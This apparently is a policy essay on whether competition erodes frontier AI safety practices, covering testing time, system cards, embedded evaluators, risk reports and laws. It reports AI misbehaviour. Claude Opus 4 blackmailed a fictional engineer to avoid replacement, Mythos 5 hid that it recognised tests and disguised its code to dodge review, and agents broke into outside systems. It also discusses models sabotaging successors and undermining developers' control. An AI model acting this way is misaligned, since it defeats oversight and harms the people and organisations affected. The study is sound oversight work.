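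OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. By 2025, companies were releasing models every few months, and each was usually a modest step from the last, so testers did not have to start from nothing. Software can also run, overnight, thousands of questions that people once asked by hand. OpenAI reported about 1,000 hours of red-teaming for the biological dangers of o3 and o4-mini, a substantial effort.

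But total hours don't show how long the testing lasted. Twenty-five people can work 1,000 hours in one week, but they will find much less than five people working for five weeks if the important discoveries build on earlier ones. Automation speeds up tests that a company already knows how to run, but it helps less with finding unexpected abilities, such as those that reportedly took two months to appear in GPT-4. The outside testers, who were best placed to contradict OpenAI, were also short of time and so had less evidence.

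These reports rely largely on unnamed insiders, some of whom may have had grievances, and the companies don't publish records of testing time that could confirm or refute them. They are still the most direct evidence that competition reduces safety. OpenAI's replies disputed the claim that its tests had become worse but did not dispute that they had become shorter. Government testers face the same pressure, because the company that gives them access already has a launch date in mind.

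### Whether testing changed a release

Voluntary government testing has clearly changed what companies release. For example, OpenAI's biological safeguards were stronger because of the British reports. The testing has had much less effect on whether or when companies release models. No company is publicly known to have cancelled or substantially delayed a model only because CAISI or the British institute advised it to. The two clear changes in timing, for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both followed pressure from officials who could do more than advise. Tech Policy Press wrote that companies in that period were probably calculating that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

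A company that expects a bad result from government testers may quietly finish a safeguard before giving them access, or postpone a launch without explaining why. Such cases would never become public, so the public record probably understates what testing achieves. The record can also overstate testing's effect, because companies like to mention the fixes they made and don't have to disclose the advice they ignored.

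How far a government review sets a company back against its competitors depends on who else takes part. Suppose one company is 20 days ahead of another. If both wait 30 days for a review, the leader stays 20 days ahead, but if only the leader waits, it ends up 10 days behind. A common review can therefore remove some of the pressure to hurry, which no company can do alone, and this would give cautious companies a reason to want one. The American framework has this effect only among the developers of closed models that join it. Companies that release open weights, and all Chinese developers, can release their models without waiting.

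Before June 2026, a company that chose to let governments test its models gave up a little time and some confidentiality. This was modest evidence of good intentions, because the company also gained free expertise and political goodwill. After the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, a company that refused a review risked weeks off the market, so taking part was much weaker evidence of what it would do if left alone.

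## Longer system cards and outside checks on them

A system card is mostly the company's own account of its model, with a few paragraphs on tests by governments and other outsiders. Some cards now run to hundreds of pages. Longer cards can give readers more to check, but the company still chooses what to include. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies and publish at least part of what they found.

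### How system cards grew

System cards grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed in 2018. A model card was supposed to explain in a page or two what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people.

OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was much more ambitious. More than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous abilities, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. But outside tests did not always come before release. A 2024 forum post, *GPT-4o system card*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assessed GPT-4o when the text version was already in use. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card nearly three months after launch.

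Safety frameworks then gave companies thresholds to report against. In May 2025, Anthropic added a long alignment assessment to the Claude 4 system card, which tests whether a model deceives people or pursues goals of its own. In one test, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. Anthropic also disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed so often.

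| Model | Company | Date of card | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 60 |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first card) | Google | April 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 319 |

These figures count the whole document, including the cover, contents and appendices. The GPT-4 figure excludes the technical report that OpenAI published with the card. Anthropic's cards became more than seven times as long in just over two years, but not every company followed this trend. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a tenth the length of the GPT-4 card, which OpenAI had published two years earlier.

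### What fills 319 pages

The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes it possible to work out how much space each subject gets:

| Part | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment assessment | 119 | 37% |
| Benchmark scores and other capabilities | 56 | 18% |
| Tests required by the Responsible Scaling Policy | 42 | 13% |
| Model welfare | 34 | 11% |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 | 6% |
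| Cybersecurity | 12 | 4% |
| Misuse of agents and prompt injection | 11 | 3% |
| Introduction, contents and appendix | 27 | 8% |

Chemical and biological weapons take up 16 of the 42 policy pages. The benchmark scores, which also help sell the model, take up more than three times as many.

Some of the extra length is valuable because it gives readers reasons to be less certain of the company's conclusions. Anthropic spends 36 pages on whether readers can trust its alignment assessment. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognized tests, sometimes without writing this in its reasoning. Cotra raises the related doubt that training may only have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks companies report. Anthropic also gives examples of bad behavior within the company, including one in which the model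 tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

A company could easily bury something important in a document this long. In this case, researchers quickly found the paragraph on secretly weakening Fable's answers about AI development, and within two days of publication Anthropic had replaced the restriction with a visible switch to an Opus model. The disclosure led to this improvement only because skilled readers went through the card immediately and were angry enough to complain.

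### Checking one claim in an early card and a recent one

A system card's quality depends less on its length than on whether readers can check a particular claim, such as that a model is below the threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI had no such threshold in 2023. Its testers found that GPT-4 could help with parts of making a weapon, and it concluded that the model alone was not enough to make one. A comparison of such claims therefore has to start with Claude 3, the first new generation of models Anthropic released after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy.

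| | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Below the threshold for ASL-3 | Below the threshold for new kinds of weapons, but treated as above the one for known weapons |
| Tests | A trial with human participants, and automated questions | Human-run tests, automated virology questions, and tasks on RNA sequences and gene-therapy viruses |
| Threshold | A 25 percent gain in accuracy over people using only Google | A description in the policy, which Anthropic applies by judgment |
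| Uncertainty | A small gain, within the 95 percent confidence interval | "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Outside input | Impressions from expert consultants | Help from the Center for AI Safety on the virology test, but no separate section on outside testing |

Readers of the Claude 3 card could check the result against the threshold to see whether Anthropic had followed its own rule. But the trial was noisy enough that Anthropic promised to use more participants next time, and the 25 percent figure came from the company's own model of the risk.

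The Mythos 5 card contains far more evidence about what the model can do in biology, and a frank warning that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It doesn't specify what numerical result would have changed the verdict. But Anthropic was also asking a harder question in 2026 than in 2024, because a trial can measure whether a model helps an amateur more than Google does, but nobody can run a trial in which teams of experts try to invent a new pathogen.

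Readers can therefore learn more about the danger from the longer card, but it makes it harder for them to tell whether the company broke its own rule. Independent review would help most here, yet the card has no separate section on outside testing for biology, as it does for AI research and cybersecurity.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It called the release experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card 22 days after the release and a fuller one after 34 days. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

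That reply doesn't address the lawmakers' complaint, because they could not check tests Google had not published. Calling a release experimental also doesn't make the model less dangerous to its users. Google did better that November, when it published a card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model", which was reasonable, because OpenAI's o3, which got a card two days later, was more capable. But exempting models on this basis lets the company decide which ones need a card, and a model can be weaker overall than its predecessor and still be worse at refusing dangerous requests. In May OpenAI opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1, which provided some of the missing information.

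xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the launch. When it released Grok 4.1 that November, the card came with the model.

All three lapses happened between March and July 2025, when the companies were releasing close competitors in quick succession, as the race-to-the-bottom thesis would predict. Google and xAI then improved while the competition continued, so competition did not steadily reduce disclosure. Criticism seems to have been enough to improve disclosure, which requires little more from a company than staff time and some embarrassment.

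### Transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, even though some system cards had become much longer. The drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers had added new questions and included companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. But long system cards also tend to leave out topics the index covers, such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model once people use it. Anthropic's description of the data behind Fable 5 takes up less than a page of its 319-page system card.

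IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM had summarized its existing practices instead of publishing a full safety framework, so a high transparency score doesn't mean a company has strong protections against catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on safety more broadly. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Some of the evidence came from the companies' own answers to a questionnaire. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI answered that outside testers had received both early versions of o3 and the versions it was considering for launch. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't mention how long the testers had. The Financial Times had reported that April that some of them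 had less than a week. Such answers make it easier for graders to spot a missing practice than a rushed one.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Companies publish a system card when they release a model, but a model can do harm before then. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule instead, and requires them to cover any internal model doing large-scale research without human direction. A system card lists what a model can do and how its safeguards performed, and a Risk Report must connect this information to specific threats.

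METR has reviewed these reports since a 2025 pilot, in which it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in the February 2026 Risk Report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument still relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests and an internal model.

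The August report is the clearest example of what public readers miss. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research included a doubling of the pace of progress. The public sentence was defensible, but it made the company look further from that threshold than it did in the private version.

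Outside review also takes time. The August report covered models as of July 15, and METR published its two reviews on October 20 and November 5, the second 113 days after the July date. Six weeks before the second review, METR had published its pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A late review can't influence a release that has already happened, but it can still correct the public record and improve the next report.

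### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses much of the danger. While only the company's staff are using a model, it might sabotage its successor. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers all its systems, which an outsider with access only to the model can't find out.

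Under OpenAI's earlier contracts, outside testers signed nondisclosure agreements and generally needed written approval before publishing research on unreleased models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI also treated the contract terms as confidential. Several companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but METR could disclose a company's private information only with that company's approval.

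In September 2026, after the agent break-ins of that summer, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organizations.

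| Evaluator | What it can see | What it may publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports on whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
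| METR, at OpenAI | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring records for it | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests | A report on released models only | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Confidential information |

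Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and is the stage when the model may learn to cheat. OpenAI can ask any of its four assessors to delay publication.

METR has much broader access at Anthropic. Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, since Anthropic can end the arrangement and a bank can't end its regulator's. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can remove information such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction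 was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions they are studying, such as whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice a model reasoning about doing so. OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. However, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined.

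Rules about assessors' conversations with employees may matter more than those about documents. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with an employee who contacts it and isn't on a pre-approved list. An employee with a serious concern about a manager's decision is unlikely to raise it under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

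Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, is to start a six-week embedded assessment at OpenAI in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because outsiders cannot otherwise test those models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body under the foundation's board, will receive the full findings, so a bad result would at least reach people with authority over the company.

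Goodfire studies the computations inside models, and the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other three assessments.

Money is another possible source of bias. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing and workspace. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to models. Both still need the companies' cooperation. The companies also have a legitimate reason to be careful about giving outsiders access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

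Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily bringing in credible assessors but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right. The new terms are clearly better than the 2025 contracts because the assessors can explain what they were not allowed to see. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within days and then delivered a narrower program, so competition was more effective at prompting the announcement than at securing the access.

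METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November, shows how much can depend on redactions. From August 12 to October 29, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, according to Brinsa. The team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and one analysis gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test tasks were assumed to be.

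The range is so wide that readers need the evidence Anthropic removed to decide where in it the truth probably lies. METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those in the embedded agreement. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a good argument against publishing the evidence but a weaker one against showing it privately to someone who isn't a competitor. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted report, and Anthropic declined. On December 4, the committee's chair asked again for a confidential copy, to be sent by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns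 that AI companies were putting "competition with their peers over public safety".

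## Why the companies adopted these measures

A company that stops its model from helping with a biological weapon may fear an attack, a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity, and usually several of these motives favor the same measure. Dates help to distinguish them, since a law can't explain a measure that companies adopted years earlier. It also helps to know whether a measure was secret, because executives who believe in the danger have reason to pay for precautions that outsiders can't see, while a company protecting its reputation would spend on what it can announce.

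### Belief that the danger is real

In spring 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic added biological safeguards when their own tests suggested that their models were close to being able to help novices create biological threats. No law then required these safeguards, and the timing is what one would expect if executives took the results seriously. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also writes that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, before the company existed and long before it had a product to sell.

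But someone who believes AI is dangerous may still want to race. Amodei also thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a leading company has more power to move others toward better practices. Both are reasons to stay ahead, though he admits that doing so speeds up the whole field. In the race model, teams cut precautions even though they also want to avoid disasters.

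Precautions that customers cannot see are better evidence than public ones that a company believes the risks are real. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026. Customers had no way of noticing the freeze, and the company had not yet discovered its agents' break-ins. Even so, the freeze had a commercial benefit, because a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product.

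Concern for reputation is a better explanation for publishing test results than for testing itself, since a company worried about its model's safety would test it whether or not anyone saw the results. In 2025, Google and xAI both published model cards late, after critics had complained.

### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on July 10, gives companies a voluntary way to comply with less paperwork and legal uncertainty. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer said the code would "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act",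 according to ITPro. Meta must still comply with the Act by other means.

The European Commission could not enforce these rules on new models until August 2026 and cannot enforce them on older ones until August 2027. Its powers include demanding access to a model and ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as DWT (2025), a law firm, reported. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out, these companies must:

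- publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators (a system card counts);
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

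The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and protections. It mainly makes a company's own promises binding, so a company with a lenient framework can comply easily.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it close to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American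 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Lawmakers weakened both laws before they were final. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. The law firm Fisher Phillips called New York's final law "narrower and less punitive" than the version its legislature had first passed. The remaining duties were close to what the leading labs already did. Both legislatures said in their findings that publishing frameworks had become a voluntary standard practice among the major developers.

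### Which measures came before the duty

| Measure | Early example | Duty that now covers it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | GPT-4, March 2023 | Report with each new frontier model (California, January 2026) | Before |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | EU rules for new models (August 2025), then California's | Before |
| Government testing before release | Anthropic and OpenAI agreements, August 2024 | None in the United States | No duty |
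| Biological classifiers | OpenAI's monitor, April 2025 | EU duty to reduce serious risks (August 2025), by any suitable method | Before |
| Stronger protection of weights | ASL-3, May 2025 | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights (California, January 2026) | Before |
| Defenses against prompt injection | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | None in California's or New York's law | No duty |
| Holding back a model | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None in California's or New York's law | No duty |
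| Evaluators inside the company | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | None in California's or New York's law | No duty |

No law in force explains why companies first adopted these measures, but they may have adopted some because they expected one. California's legislature had been considering SB 53 since January 2025, months before the biological classifiers appeared. The bill can't explain Anthropic's 2023 framework, which was one of the models for later laws.

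Once a law requires every company to adopt a measure, we can learn little from its survival about what companies would do under competition alone. Suppose two rivals could each save $500,000 by not writing a system card for their next model. If both write one without a law, competition has not pushed them to stop. If a law threatens a $1 million fine for not publishing one, a sincere company and an insincere one will both publish, and outsiders can't tell them apart. The law also removes the disadvantage of being careful, since the rival has to pay for a system card too. But a fine of this size protects only cheap measures, because a company that could gain a month on its rivals by breaking a promise might make far more than $1 million.

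Google and xAI improved their model cards after being criticized, but by then the EU's rules applied to new models and California's governor had signed SB 53. Preparing to comply with these laws may explain part of the improvement.

Some of Anthropic's system cards were probably still voluntary, because neither state requires a report on a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. One reader replied in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, that Mythos and Fable may have needed more. Kaplan's disclosure also shows how quickly such a threshold can become outdated as training becomes more efficient.

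Anthropic's disclosure of its agents' break-ins in July 2026 probably went beyond what the law required, too. California's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. But OpenAI had just disclosed a similar attack, so Anthropic had reason to fear that someone would eventually find out.

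### Lawsuits and the threat of government action

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general sued on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

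These suits came too late to have caused the safeguards of 2025, and they concern harm to users rather than mass-casualty weapons. Liability is also least effective at deterring the largest disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of harm, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so even if it were certain to lose in court, it would have too little reason to prevent the disaster.

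California's suit of November 16 relates more directly to these measures. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A win for California would give every lab a financial reason to contain its agents during tests. It could also make companies less frank, because a warning about a behavior in a system card is good evidence that the company foresaw it.

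Companies had a more immediate reason to fear the federal government after export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June. That month, members of Congress from both parties proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, but they would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats then won control of both houses of Congress starting in January 2027, which made new rules more likely, according to Stanton (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

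A company that expects regulation can gain by acting early, because lawmakers may then copy what it already does, as they did with safety frameworks. The motives behind the measures of autumn 2026, such as embedded evaluators and Anthropic's pause in releases, are therefore harder to judge than the motives behind those of spring 2025.

### What customers pay for

Business customers have reason to pay for safeguards that protect them, such as defenses against prompt injection. By mid-2026 Anthropic led OpenAI among corporate customers. Its safeguards evidently had not ruined its business, but customers may have chosen Claude for its coding ability rather than its safety.

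Customers have mostly asked companies to loosen safeguards that protect other people. Biologists complained about blocked questions, businesses objected to Anthropic keeping their data for 30 days, and Anthropic relaxed both measures. Security firms go through identity checks to get models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, so customers did not pay more for the safer model. Even Amodei claims only that customers "sometimes" push other companies toward responsible practices.

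A safeguard can still be profitable if it brings in enough extra sales. Suppose a company sells $2 billion of access to its models a year and spends $1 billion running them. A safeguard that adds 1 percent to running costs pays for itself if sales rise by about 1 percent, after subtracting sales lost because of false positives. Sales would have to rise by about 31 percent to cover the 23.7 percent overhead of Anthropic's 2025 research classifiers. A few large customers could make a cheap safeguard worthwhile by insisting on it. But a bank that wants its own data protected has little reason to insist on a filter for virology questions.

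### Staff, leaders and the calls for a slowdown

Frontier labs also compete for researchers, some of whom worry about what they are building. The warning that Anthropic's safety team gave Amodei before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have contributed to the company's early start on ASL-3, though its test results also supported starting early.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They addressed the government instead of asking their employers to stop alone, which suggests that many saw the race as a problem no single company could solve.

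In September, Amodei made his own call for three steps. Companies would give evaluators employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. On November 30, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and pacing of frontier AI development. Under such a speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

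Axios reported that David Sacks, who had helped stop the first version of the federal testing order in May, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when companies shape a rule for their own benefit, for example by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) likewise describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier lab, and reports that the idea was poorly received outside Anthropic.

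The critics are right that Anthropic could benefit. It may lose its lead if it waits 90 days alone, but it keeps the lead if every company has to wait 90 days at the same stage. However, a rule has to protect a company's position in this way to let it be cautious without falling behind, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that the rule is bad for the public. The criticism applies more to audits and embedded evaluators, because a small company would find them harder to pay for.

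Amodei answers that Anthropic has already taken first steps toward following these principles on its own. This is some evidence of sincerity, since a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would wait until the law applied to everyone. The companies also have a legal reason to ask for a law. Felstead explains that fear of antitrust action can deter competitors from working together on safety, and courts might treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal restriction of output.

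### Whether one company's example lifts the rest

Anthropic makes a larger claim about its own conduct, which it calls the "race to the top". Amodei expects other companies to face pressure from recruits and also to adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He argues that the industry could therefore be safer with Anthropic in it than without it. Like the race-to-the-bottom thesis, this claim compares the real world with one that nobody can observe.

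In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed its record and pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, that some companies had added biological classifiers, and that governments had begun to require frameworks. It also admitted that its thresholds had been less effective than it hoped at persuading other companies and governments to act.

The dates fit the claim better for frameworks than for classifiers, since OpenAI had its first biological monitor running before Anthropic activated ASL-3. OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how his company's pretraining loss had changed over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to be useful, and labs had rarely shared such data. Pachocki proposed that each lab commit not to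 cross certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures the next month, "responding in kind", though he thought loss had drawbacks as a basis for limits.

Minutes or emails from other companies showing that executives adopted a measure because recruits had mentioned Anthropic would be better evidence for Amodei's account. It would also help if a rival copied an expensive measure that no law required and that its own test results did not show to be necessary. If Anthropic's example influences other companies, they should also weaken their commitments when it does, as Williams and Freund feared when it rewrote its policy. If they had ignored the removal of the pause commitment, that would be good for safety but would suggest that Anthropic's example matters less than it thinks.

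### The case that companies keep only what is cheap

A frontier lab that was willing to spend money on safety but never to lose its competitive position would publish frameworks and long system cards, pay for classifiers, and invite outside testers. It would also shorten tests before a launch, narrow a standard it was about to miss, and remove any promise to stop. If labs behave this way, even very large safety budgets are little evidence that they would give up their position for safety, because months of delay would cost a lab more than all of that spending.

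The companies appear to have favored measures that interfered little with their business. In April 2025, OpenAI added a monitor for biological risks to o3 without being required to, but some testers reportedly had less than a week with the model. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against as many insiders, eight days before activating the rest of ASL-3. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pause commitment but kept ASL-3, which it said it had introduced "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". California's lawmakers made a similar choice when they kept the published frameworks and dropped the audits.

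Other cases don't fit. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for nine weeks in 2026, although its lead made waiting easier. OpenAI let false refusals of biology questions rise almost fivefold with GPT-6 Astra that September, when competition was fierce. This probably annoyed customers but did not delay the model. Anthropic provided more direct counterexamples when it paused some of its riskier training that summer and general releases from November 30. OpenAI had also slowed some training.

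Frontier AI companies do sometimes slow down, but cynicism about their promises is justified. The labs have been willing to pause when they could decide when to start and end the pause, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have stopped because a promise made years earlier required it while a rival was close behind. Anthropic's current pause would be much better evidence that companies will slow down despite competition if it lasted after OpenAI or Google had released a clearly stronger model.
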